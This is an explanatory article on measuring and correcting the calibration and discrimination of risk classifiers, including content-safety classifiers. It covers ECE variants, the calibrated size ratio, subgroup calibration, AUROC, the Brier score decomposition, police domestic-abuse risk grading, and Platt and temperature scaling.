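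Some researchers propose keeping the bins but choosing them better. Pavlovic reviews work that found that bins with equal numbers of cases reduce the bias. Kängsepp and colleagues choose the number of bins by cross-validation. They fit the diagram on part of the data and keep the number that best predicts outcomes in the rest.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues measure calibration without bins, so the result does not depend on how bins are chosen. They sort the cases by score and keep a running total of outcome minus score, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the classifier is calibrated, the total stays near zero. In the table above, the total is +7 after the first group, then +2, −8, −20 and −48. The difference between the highest and lowest totals is 55, or 0.055 per case, while chance alone would give about 0.018.

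*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) also sorts the cases by score, then multiplies each case's error (outcome minus score) by its neighbour's. Neighbours have almost the same score. If the classifier is calibrated, their errors are unrelated and the products average about zero. If its scores are too high or too low in that region, both errors tend to have the same sign and the average is positive. The resulting measure, rankECE, has an expected value of zero only for a perfectly calibrated classifier, whereas binned ECE can be zero for a miscalibrated one. The paper also restates a proof that no method, including rankECE, can guarantee an accurate estimate of the true ECE, however large the sample, without some assumption about how the true frequency varies with the score.

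Other measures address narrower problems. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a second classifier trained on the scores, which helps when there are many classes. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) is for data whose labels are probabilities, such as the share of raters who called a comment toxic.

#### The calibrated size ratio

Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose the calibrated size ratio (CSR) to give more weight to confident mistakes:

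CSR = (1 / N) × Σ 1 / (1 − confidence), summed over the wrong verdicts

A wrong verdict adds 2.2 to the sum if its confidence was 0.55 and 20 if it was 0.95. A calibrated classifier has an expected CSR of 1. A CSR of 10 means a calibrated classifier would need a dataset ten times as large to make this many errors at these levels of confidence.

If every verdict in the table had its bin's average confidence, CSR would be 2.06. The bin from 0.9 to 1.0 would account for 65% of the sum, compared with 45% of the ECE. A CSR of 2.06 is more than eight standard deviations above 1, according to Martin-Maroto and colleagues' formula for chance variation.

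They also prove that ECE can be tiny while CSR is arbitrarily large. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 verdicts, each with 0.999999 confidence, and one is wrong. Accuracy is 0.999, so ECE is just under 0.001, but CSR is 1,000. In tests on 15 datasets, isotonic regression, a common method of correcting scores, made this kind of overconfidence more frequent. CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets before the correction and on ten after it.

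CSR works better alongside ECE than in place of it, because CSR is an average and its errors can cancel too. If 25 of 100 verdicts at 0.5 are wrong and 15 of 100 at 0.9 are wrong, CSR is exactly 1, although the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.25 and 0.05. CSR also counts mistaken "low risk" and "high risk" verdicts at 0.97 the same. A company that worries more about missed harm should compute CSR separately for the "low risk" verdicts.

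### Why calibration depends on the population

A supplier may report a low calibration error, but the figure describes the dataset on which the supplier measured it. The argument that it need not hold elsewhere has four steps:

1. The classifier gives the same text the same score wherever it runs.
2. It is calibrated at 0.55 on a population only if 55% of the texts there with that score are harmful.
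3. Texts that score 0.55 can be harmful at different rates in two populations.
4. If the rates differ, at most one of them is 55%, so the classifier is miscalibrated on at least one of the populations.

Only the third step is open to dispute. If the text alone determined the probability of harm, a classifier that gave every text exactly that probability would be calibrated on any mix of texts. But the same words can carry different risks in different places. "How do I get past this login screen?" may come from an employee at an IT helpdesk or from a thief on a forum for stolen phones. The definition of harm can also change while the traffic stays the same, and Roitman lists updated safety criteria among the shifts that existing calibration methods do not allow for.

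*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) defines calibration "with respect to distribution" D, where D is a population of inputs and labels. Under this definition, it is incomplete to say that a classifier is calibrated without saying on which population.

Tests of Jev, the general-purpose classifier that Molas criticised, show that calibration can vary a lot with the data and the task. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found an average ECE of 0.074 over 33 datasets. On single yes-or-no questions, Jev's probabilities were slightly underconfident. When several labels could apply to one text, its "yes" probabilities were too high, and ECE was 0.168.

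A correction is also tied to the population it was fitted on. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct, on eight kinds of task such as mathematics and summarization. When they fitted a correction called Platt scaling on one task and applied it to another, it made the scores worse in 34% of 448 such transfers. When they fitted it on only 16 labelled answers from the new task, it made the scores worse in 12% of cases. With temperature scaling, the figures were 13% and 9%. Each task had only 40 items, so individual transfers are noisy, but on average even a few labels from the new task worked better than a correction fitted on another task.

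Labels are necessary because the same unlabelled texts can be consistent with very different rates of harm. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary populations that have identical inputs. A quarter of the cases are positive in one population and three quarters in the other. Without labels they look the same, so any method must return the same score for both, and that score is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. Saerens and colleagues' procedure can estimate a new base rate from scores alone only because it assumes that the cases within each class have not changed.

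### Telling the model about the population

Language models may offer a way around the first step of the argument, because their scores can depend on a description of the platform as well as on the text. If a company states in the instructions that 10% of its conversations are harmful, the model could give the same text a lower score than it would for a company that states half are. One model could therefore, in principle, be calibrated for both companies.

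This works only if the model adjusts by the right amount. When the stated base rate falls from 50% to 10%, a score of 0.55 should fall to 0.12, as in the earlier base-rate correction. Half that adjustment to the logit would give 0.29, and one and a half times the adjustment would give 0.04.

Both kinds of error occur in practice. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether a person or an AI had written German texts, and varied the stated base rate. The six base models, trained only to predict text, adjusted their log-odds too little, while most of the versions further trained as assistants adjusted them too much. The size of the error may differ for safety classifiers, because authorship is a different task from detecting harm and the models were poor at it.

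In an even simpler case, Molas cites a user's report that Jev gave a probability of 0.92 that a fair coin would land heads, even though the correct probability was in the question. This shows that a model may not use a rate included in its instructions, though one anecdote cannot show how common such failures are.

A base rate also leaves out what the harmless conversations look like, which may differ between two platforms with the same rate. A company can still include the base rate in the model's instructions, and this may well help, but it needs labelled conversations from its own traffic to check whether the resulting scores are calibrated.

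### Calibration within subgroups

A score can be calibrated across a company's whole traffic and still be far off for some of its users. Suppose 1,000 conversations score 0.55, of which 800 are in English and 200 are in other languages. If 400 of the English conversations and 150 of the others are high risk, the overall rate is 55%, which matches the score. But the rate is 50% in English and 75% in the other languages.

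Subgroup calibration requires the score to match the frequency within every group g:

P(Y = 1 | score = s, group = g) = s

Scores that are calibrated in every group are also calibrated overall, but scores can be calibrated overall and still be too high for one group and too low for another.

Khan and Misri found signs of such differences between languages in Laya. Among questions with three to five options, average confidence was 0.22 below accuracy in Japanese and 0.15 above it in Arabic. The multilingual test had only 322 items in 12 languages, about 27 for each, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, a single correction for all these questions would move the scores for both languages in the same direction, which would make calibration worse in one of them.

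Nobody can check every possible subgroup. Smaller groups contain fewer cases, and a group of one conversation has no frequency to compare with the score. A company therefore has to choose the groups in advance, for example by language, product, type of harm, or whether the user seems to be disguising a request. Estimating the rate of harm near 0.55 to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 labelled conversations for each group, or about 3,800 for ten languages.

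## Discrimination, or whether scores separate the risk levels

Suppose a company has time to read 50 of yesterday's 10,000 conversations. Calibrated scores may not help it choose which 50. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that reliable forecasts (meteorologists' term for calibrated ones) are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. To choose well, the company needs scores that tend to be higher for high-risk conversations than for harmless ones.

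### Counting pairs of cases

A classifier's hit rate at a given threshold is the share of positive cases that score at or above the threshold, which is one minus the miss rate. Its false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases that score at or above the threshold. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis for all thresholds.

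In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) work through a radiology example. One reader rated 109 CT images from 1 ("definitely normal") to 5 ("definitely abnormal"). Of these images, 51 were actually abnormal and 58 were normal.

| Ratings that count as abnormal | Abnormal images caught | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 33 (65%) | 2 (3%) |
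| 4 and 5 | 44 (86%) | 13 (22%) |
| 3 to 5 | 46 (90%) | 19 (33%) |
| 2 to 5 | 48 (94%) | 25 (43%) |
| 1 to 5 | 51 (100%) | 58 (100%) |

Straight lines from the corner (0, 0) through these five points form the ROC curve, and the area under it is 0.893.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Pairing each abnormal image with each normal one gives 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs. The abnormal image had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, the two tied in 310, and the normal image had the higher rating in 161. With ties counting half, the total is 2,642, and 2,642 / 2,958 = 0.893. The reader would be right this often if they saw one image of each kind and had to pick the abnormal one, guessing when both looked the same.

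Dividing the plot into 58 columns and 51 rows, with one cell for each pair of images, shows why the two methods agree. As the threshold falls, the curve goes up one row for each abnormal image the threshold passes and right one column for each normal image. A cell ends up under the curve if the threshold passes the pair's abnormal image first, which means that image had the higher rating. Where normal and abnormal images tie, the curve runs diagonally and leaves half of the tied area below it.

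### Three classifiers that score near 0.55

The following three classifiers all give scores close to 0.55, but their AUROCs range from chance to perfect.

The *constant* classifier gives every conversation a score of 0.55, and 55% of the conversations are high risk. Like the spam filter that gave every email 0.6, it is calibrated but does not distinguish between cases. Every pair of conversations has tied scores, so the classifier's AUROC is 0.5.

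The *weak* classifier gives half the conversations a score of 0.55 and the other half 0.45. Because it is calibrated, out of 1,000 conversations, 275 of the 500 at 0.55 are high risk, as are 225 of the 500 at 0.45. That makes 500 high-risk and 500 harmless conversations, which form 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of one high-risk and one harmless conversation. The high-risk one scores higher in 275 × 275 = 75,625 pairs, and the two tie in 123,750. Counting each tie as half gives 137,500, so the AUROC is 137,500 / 250,000 = 0.55.

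This is true in general. If a calibrated classifier gives only the scores p and 1 − p, with p above 0.5, and the two classes are equally common, its AUROC is p:

1. Let w be the share of cases that score p. Because the classifier is calibrated, the base rate is wp + (1 − w)(1 − p). The base rate is one half, which is possible only if w is one half.
2. By Bayes' rule, the share of positive cases that score p is (½ × p) / ½ = p. The share of negative cases that score p is 1 − p.
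3. A random positive case therefore scores above a random negative one with probability p × p. They tie with probability 2p(1 − p).
4. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is p² + p(1 − p) = p.

This result requires classes of equal size. If 46% of conversations were high risk, a calibrated classifier with the same two scores would give 0.55 to only a tenth of all conversations, and its AUROC would be 0.52.

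The *compressed* classifier gives every high-risk conversation 0.55 and every low-risk one 0.54. Its AUROC is 1 because every high-risk conversation scores above every low-risk one. Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, gives the same example with scores of 0.52 and 0.51. The scores are very poor as probabilities, because conversations at 0.55 are always high risk and those at 0.54 never are. If half the conversations were high risk, these errors would largely cancel in a calibration check with a single bin from 0.5 to 0.6.

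So a reviewer who sees 0.55 should expect harm 55% of the time if the score came from the constant or weak classifier, and every time if it came from the compressed one. The reviewer can't tell from the score alone which classifier produced it.

#### Scores spread from 0 to 1

A *wide* classifier has calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Of the conversations it scores at 0.55, 55% are high risk, just as with the weak classifier, but its AUROC is 0.83.

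The calculation is short. Among cases with score s, a share s is positive, so the density of scores is 2s for positive cases and 2(1 − s) for negative ones. The probability that a random negative case scores below s is then 2s − s². Averaging this over the positive cases gives

AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2s(2s − s²) ds = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

Cook credits this result to Diamond, who derived it as the maximum AUROC for a calibrated model when risk is spread evenly over a population. Gail and Pfeiffer, whom Cook also cites, showed that the maximum depends on how widely risk varies. If the average risk of a disease is 10% and nearly everyone is close to that average, even a perfectly calibrated model cannot exceed 0.63. With more variation, the maximum rises to 0.76 or higher. A perfectly calibrated model can reach an AUROC of 1 only if every score is 0 or 1, so one that returns a 0.55 cannot.

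A wide spread is informative only if the scores are related to the outcome. Random numbers between 0 and 1 are as spread out as the wide classifier's scores, but their AUROC is 0.5. When scores are calibrated, a wider spread means that the classifier has separated cases with different chances of harm. Distinguishing the wide classifier from the weak one requires the scores and outcomes of many cases, not just a single score.

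### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, coded 1 for high risk and 0 otherwise. At a confidence score of 0.55, the squared difference is (1 − 0.55)² = 0.2025 for a high-risk conversation and 0.55² = 0.3025 for any other. The best possible Brier score is 0, and a classifier that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25.

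In 1973, the meteorologist Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert gives the formulas in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. Cases with the same score form a group. Group k has n_k cases with score P_k, and f_k is the share of them that are positive. N is the total number of cases, and b is the base rate.

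- Reliability = Σ (n_k / N) × (f_k − P_k)²
- Resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (f_k − b)²
- Uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability is a penalty, despite its name, and it is 0 when the classifier is calibrated. Resolution is higher when rates of harm differ more between groups with different scores. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every classifier on the same data.

| Classifier | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
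|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (0.55) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| Weak (0.55 or 0.45) | 0.55 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2500 | 0.2475 |
| Compressed (0.55 or 0.54) | 1.00 | 0.2471 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2471 |
| Wide (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.1667 |

The Brier score alone doesn't distinguish the weak classifier from the compressed one. Both score about 0.247, but the compressed one has 100 times the resolution.

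Siegert's derivation shows that replacing each score with the observed frequency in its group lowers the Brier score by exactly the reliability term. For the compressed classifier, 0.55 becomes 1 and 0.54 becomes 0, which lowers its Brier score to 0. The weak classifier's scores already match the observed frequencies, so nothing changes. Resolution is the amount by which these corrected scores improve on the Brier score from always predicting the base rate.

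When scores are calibrated, f_k equals P_k, so resolution is the variance of the scores, which is why their spread matters. The weak classifier's scores are all 0.05 from their average, so its resolution is 0.05² = 0.0025.

*Calibration Is Not Discrimination*, an interactive lesson, shows the opposite change, in which calibration gets worse but the order of the scores stays the same. It starts with simulated probabilities that are nearly calibrated and makes them too extreme and too high. AUROC stays at 0.7963, while expected calibration error rises from 0.009 to 0.138 and the Brier score rises from 0.184 to 0.208. Because the order does not change, the increase in the Brier score comes entirely from its reliability term.

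The decomposition can mislead when the sample has few cases per distinct score. If 1,000 conversations all have different scores, each is its own group, and its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. The formulas then give the maximum resolution, even for random scores. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns more generally that decomposing sample data overstates how good the scores could become after correction. Grouping similar scores and testing the correction on new cases both reduce this problem.

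### Proper scoring rules and what to report

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each combination of score and outcome, and it is proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. If the true probability is q and the classifier reports p, the expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p = q. If a conversation has a 55% chance of being high risk, the expected penalty is 0.2475 for a score of 0.55 and 0.37 for a score of 0.90. The absolute difference between score and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. It would give an expected penalty of 0.495 for a score of 0.55 and 0.45 for a score of 1, so a classifier would do better by reporting certainty than by reporting the true probability.

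The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes much more severely, and the penalty is infinite if the classifier gave the actual outcome a probability of 0. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* shows that every proper scoring rule can be split into parts for reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

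Researchers disagree about whether to publish these parts. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) argue in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that calibration measures should play no role in judging how good a classifier's probabilities are. If one system has a lower calibration error and another has a lower error rate, developers cannot tell from those two figures which system to use. They can tell from an average proper score, because it is the average loss from the decisions someone would make by treating the scores as probabilities. Ferrer and Ramos consider calibration neither necessary nor sufficient for useful scores, and think developers should measure it only to find out whether a system needs a correction.

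In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) recommend three separate graphs: a reliability diagram for calibration, an ROC curve for discrimination, and a curve of overall performance at each decision threshold. Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues describe a similar division in medicine, where researchers have traditionally used the Brier score for overall performance, AUROC for discrimination and other statistics for calibration.

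A forecast can discriminate better than another and still have a worse Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four sets of solar flare forecasts, including one from the Korean Space Weather Agency and one from Trinity College Dublin. The Dublin forecast discriminated better (0.052 against 0.035 on a measure like resolution), but its poor calibration gave it a worse Brier score, 0.193 against 0.184. Correcting the calibration of both would reverse their order, at least on the same data, with Brier scores of about 0.159 for the Dublin forecast and 0.177 for the Korean one. Even without that correction, the Dublin forecast has the better logarithmic score, because the Korean forecast's average penalty was infinite.

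Ferrer and Ramos are right that calibration error is a bad basis for choosing between classifiers, since the constant classifier would rank first. Their advice works best for a buyer who must use the scores as given and knows how serious each kind of mistake is. Many companies can set their own threshold or correct the scores. For them, the compressed classifier is far better than the weak one because a threshold of 0.545 makes every verdict right, but this is visible only when the parts of the overall score are reported separately. A reviewer who reads 0.55 as a probability also needs to know how often conversations near that score were harmful, which can't be determined from an average penalty over all scores. Publishing the overall score with its parts serves all of these users.

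### What an AUROC of 0.55 is worth

An AUROC of 0.55 on a small test may be nothing but chance. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error, where θ is the AUROC, n₁ the number of positive cases and n₀ the number of negative ones:

SE = √([θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀))

Q₁ is the probability that two random positive cases both score above one random negative case, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive case scores above two random negative ones. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) uses a common approximation, Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ).

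With 100 cases in each class and θ = 0.55, Q₁ is 0.379, Q₂ is 0.390 and the standard error is 0.041. The 95% interval runs from 0.47 to 0.63, which includes 0.5. Each case appears in 100 of the 10,000 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.005, about eight times too small. An AUROC of 0.55 is clearly better than chance only with roughly 250 or more cases in each class.

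The estimate is less certain when high-risk conversations are rare. If 20 out of 1,000 labelled conversations are high risk, the standard error is 0.067, which is larger than with 100 conversations of each kind, even though the sample is five times as large.

Suppose a very large test confirms the AUROC of 0.55, and the scores in each class follow normal distributions with the same variance, at least after some rescaling that keeps their order. The two class averages are then only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

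| AUROC | Positives caught at 1% false alarms | Positives caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 1.6% | 13% |
| 0.80 | 13% | 46% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 85% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 98% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.55 catches 16 of every 1,000 high-risk conversations. Flagging conversations at random would catch 10.

These figures depend on the normal model. Hanley and McNeil report that it agrees reasonably well with studies of perception and medical imaging, but they caution that scores calculated by a statistical model may not follow it. For example, a keyword filter might match 100 of every 1,000 high-risk conversations and no harmless ones, and give all other conversations the same low score. Its AUROC would also be 0.55, but it would catch those 100 conversations with no false alarms. A company that can tolerate few false alarms should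 therefore look at the left end of the ROC curve, where the false-alarm rate is low, as well as the area under it.

A higher AUROC also does not guarantee better decisions at a given threshold. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues give two rankings of five positive and five negative cases. The first has an AUROC of 0.84 and the second 0.64. But if the top five cases count as positive, the first ranking classifies 60% of cases correctly and the second 80%. The second ranking puts one positive case at the bottom and one negative case at the top, so many positive-negative pairs are in the wrong order, but only two cases are misclassified.

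AUROC uses only ranks, so it can also barely change when a model improves in ways that matter for individuals. In the Women's Health Study, which followed 26,901 initially healthy women for about ten years, adding LDL cholesterol to a model based on age raised AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.71, although LDL clearly helped to predict heart disease and strokes. Cook notes that a marker that triples a person's risk may hardly affect AUROC, yet it could raise one patient's estimated risk from 8% to 24% and so change the treatment.

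### Three or more risk levels

AUROC compares two groups, so it does not directly apply to low, medium and high risk. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call its use for multi-level risk assessments "mathematically incoherent". The tools they study predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone is arrested again, and use thresholds to divide the scores into risk levels. In their example, they halve every score but keep the same thresholds. AUROC stays at 1, but people who belong in the medium group are now labeled low risk, and those who belong in the high group are labeled medium risk.

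The example is correct, but halving the thresholds as well would restore the groups. It therefore shows that AUROC cannot detect poor calibration, which is also true with two classes. A more basic problem arises when the risk levels are themselves the classes. Someone must then merge two of them before computing an AUROC, and the result can be high even if the scores completely fail to separate those two levels.

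A classifier's AUROC for high risk against everything else can be high even if its scores don't separate medium from high risk at all. Suppose that of 1,000 conversations, 900 are low risk, 80 medium and 20 high, and that the classifier's score for high risk is 0.10 on every low-risk conversation and 0.55 on all the others. A random high-risk conversation scores above the 900 low-risk ones and ties with the 80 medium-risk ones. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (900 + 40) / 980 = 0.96.

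A separate AUROC for each pair of levels reveals the problem. It is 1 for low against medium, 1 for low against high and 0.5 for medium against high. Hand and Till extended AUROC to several classes by averaging over such pairs. The average here would be 0.83, which again hides the 0.5, so it is better to publish all three values. Five levels would have ten pairs, and a supplier could then prioritise neighbouring levels and pairs whose levels lead to different actions.

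Pairwise AUROC, like the ordinary kind, does not measure whether the scores are right as probabilities. The ranked probability score does, and it takes the order of the levels into account. For three levels it is

RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)²

F₁ is the score for low risk, and F₂ is the sum of the scores for low and medium. O₁ is 1 if the true level is low and 0 otherwise. O₂ is 1 if the true level is low or medium and 0 otherwise. The ranked probability score is the sum of two Brier penalties, one for each boundary between levels. It is a proper scoring rule, and lower is better.

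Two of the earlier conversations received the verdict "low risk, confidence 0.55". The first had scores of 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01 for low, medium and high, and the second had 0.55, 0.01 and 0.44. If both are actually low risk, the Brier score, summed over the three levels, gives each a penalty of 0.396. The ranked probability score gives the first a penalty of 0.203 and the second 0.396, because it penalizes probability on high more than probability on medium. It weights the step from low to medium the same as the step from medium to high, so a company that considers the second step more important would have to give it more weight.

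### A police protocol that barely separated the levels

Most police forces in England and Wales assess risk in domestic abuse cases with a questionnaire called DASH, and the assessment's AUROC turned out to be close to 0.55. The responding officer asks the victim 27 questions about matters such as injuries, threats and isolation, then uses the answers and professional judgement to grade the case as standard, medium or high risk. Victims in high-risk cases receive more protection.

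In *Dashing Hopes?*, Turner, Medina and Brown (2019) compared these grades with what happened over the following year in 41,570 cases involving current or former partners. Police learned of later serious harm in 5.6% of cases.

| Officer's grade | Share of cases with later serious harm | Share of other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.2% | 76.7% |
| Medium | 27.0% | 19.7% |
| High | 5.7% | 3.5% |

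Counting pairs from this table gives an AUROC of about 0.547. Turner and colleagues estimated 0.544 from data they had not used to fit their model. The table and the base rate imply that serious harm followed in about 5% of standard cases, 7.5% of medium cases and 9% of high-risk cases. The grades are in the right order, but serious harm was only slightly more common in high-risk cases than in medium ones.

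Low figures like these may partly reflect successful protection. If the police prevented violence in some high-risk cases, those cases count as mistakes even though the officer graded them correctly. Turner and colleagues accept this but doubt that it changes much, because officers had graded only 3.7% of cases as high risk, and 94.3% of the cases with later serious harm had not been graded high risk.

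Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, found even weaker results in Greater Manchester. They merged the standard and medium grades and checked whether violence with injury or a sexual offence followed each call within a year. Such an offence followed 11.8% of calls. Officers had graded 11.2% of the calls followed by an offence as high risk, and 8.2% of the rest. With only two grades, AUROC is the average of the hit rate (11.2%) and one minus the false-alarm rate (8.2%), which gives 0.515.

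The officers' grades were right in 82.3% of cases. A rule that uses only the base rate, and so predicts no violence for anyone, would have been right in 88.2%. Accuracy is a poor standard here, since the base-rate rule misses every victim who is attacked again. But the grades also did little to rule out violence, which followed 11.5% of the calls that officers had not graded high risk, compared with 11.8% of all calls.

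The questionnaire answers contained more information than the officers' grades. Grogger and colleagues trained models on both, giving a missed attack ten times the weight of a false alarm. The share of supposedly safer cases that ended in violence fell to 7.7% with one method and 7.9% with another. The second method missed 634 attacks in the test data, compared with 1,702 for the officers' grades, but raised many more false alarms. Models based on criminal histories did even better. In Turner and colleagues' data, a model based on the answers reached an AUROC of 0.596, up from 0.544 but still low.

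### AUROC for harm and AUROC for correct verdicts

Papers on classifiers use AUROC to measure two things. So far, the positive cases have been the harmful ones, and AUROC has measured whether they get higher "high risk" scores than harmless ones. In other papers, the positive cases are the classifier's correct verdicts, and AUROC measures whether the classifier is more confident when right than when wrong. *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2021) uses AUROC in this second sense.

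The AUROC for harm and the AUROC for correct verdicts can differ widely for the same classifier. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives half of all conversations a high-risk score of 0.95 and the other half 0.05. By the proof above, its AUROC for harm is 0.95. But its confidence is 0.95 in every verdict, whether "high risk" or "harmless", so confidence doesn't help find the mistakes, and the AUROC for correct verdicts is 0.5.

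The reverse can happen too:

| Conversations | High-risk score | Verdict | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 high risk | 0.9 | High risk | 0.9 | Yes |
| 50 high risk | 0.4 | Harmless | 0.6 | No |
| 50 harmless | 0.1 | Harmless | 0.9 | Yes |
| 50 harmless | 0.6 | High risk | 0.6 | No |

Half of these verdicts are wrong, and the AUROC for harm is only 0.75. The AUROC for correct verdicts is 1, because every correct verdict has a confidence of 0.9 and every wrong one has a confidence of 0.6. A company could therefore rely on the verdicts at 0.9 and have people check the rest. AUROC for harm matters more when a company wants to read the most dangerous conversations first, and AUROC for correct verdicts matters more when it wants to know which verdicts to check.

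Better calibration does not always improve AUROC for correct verdicts. Singh and colleagues tested several training methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Label smoothing, which trains a classifier on slightly softened labels instead of zeros and ones, reduced expected calibration error from 0.191 to 0.058, but AUROC for correct verdicts fell from 0.852 to 0.815. Singh and colleagues suspect that methods like this lower the confidence of right and wrong verdicts alike. Another method, which trains the classifier to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, raised that AUROC to 0.881. It reduced calibration error only to 0.125, and accuracy fell slightly, from 72.1% to 71.5%.

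## Methods for calibrating a classifier's scores

A company can usually correct badly calibrated scores without retraining the classifier. It applies a calibration map, a function that takes the classifier's score and returns a better-calibrated one. Because the map needs only the score, it also works on a classifier that the company rents and cannot inspect.

Most methods follow the same procedure:

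1. Collect cases from the traffic on which the classifier will run, leaving out its training examples, and have people label them.
2. Divide the cases into two parts at random, keeping near-duplicates, such as messages from one conversation, in the same part.
3. Fit the map on the first part, so that it predicts the labels from the scores as well as possible.
4. Measure calibration and the Brier score on the second part.

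A classifier is usually right more often on its training examples than on new cases, so a calibration map fitted to the training examples would leave the scores too high.

Kängsepp and colleagues treat the third step as a regression that predicts the label (0 or 1) from the score. They fit it by minimising the average penalty under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Any reduction in the expected penalty brings the new scores closer to the true frequencies.

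The methods differ in the shapes they allow for the function that maps raw scores to calibrated ones. The table applies four of them to the invented two-class classifier that had an expected calibration error of 0.062. In this example, the function takes the classifier's confidence in a verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is right. For simplicity, every verdict in a group has that group's average confidence.

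| Confidence | Verdicts | Share right | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.86 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.97 | 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

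On these verdicts, Platt scaling reduces calibration error to 0.013, temperature scaling to 0.024, isotonic regression to 0.002 and histogram binning to 0. Histogram binning reaches 0 only because it copies the observed shares, including their chance errors, so the fourth step uses other cases.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling multiplies the logit z by one number and adds another:

new score = σ(az + b)

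John Platt introduced the method in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose raw outputs are not probabilities. Fitting it means finding the multiplier a and the shift b that give the lowest average logarithmic score. In the table, a is 0.57 and b is 0.25. The multiplier shrinks the high logits and the shift raises all of them, so 0.97 falls to 0.90 while 0.55 rises to 0.59.

The shift b corrects a wrong base rate. The earlier base-rate correction is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b equal to the logarithm of the ratio of new to old prior odds. Going from balanced data to a base rate of 10% gives b = −2.20, which changes a score of 0.55 to 0.12.

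Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it needs few labels. But it makes the new logit a straight-line function of the old one, so it cannot correct a classifier whose scores are too high at 0.6, too low at 0.8 and too high again at 0.95. Beta calibration estimates a third number, which allows the function to curve somewhat. Its formula is σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c), where p is the old score, and it reduces to Platt scaling when a and b are equal.

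Some software, including the popular scikit-learn library, uses the score itself in Platt's formula instead of the logit. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) found that this version made predictions worse on a large set of two-class tasks. One likely reason is that no values of a and b leave the scores unchanged in this version, so it distorts the scores of even a perfectly calibrated classifier. With logits, setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves the scores unchanged.

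### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single number T, the temperature:

new score = σ(z / T)

With T = 3, a score of 0.94 falls to 0.71, since dividing its logit of 2.75 by 3 gives 0.92. A score of 0.55 has a logit of 0.20, which becomes 0.07 and gives a new score of 0.52. A score of 0.999 falls to 0.91. With two classes, any T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and any T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1.

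*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities "vary too much". Guo and colleagues popularized it for neural networks in 2017.

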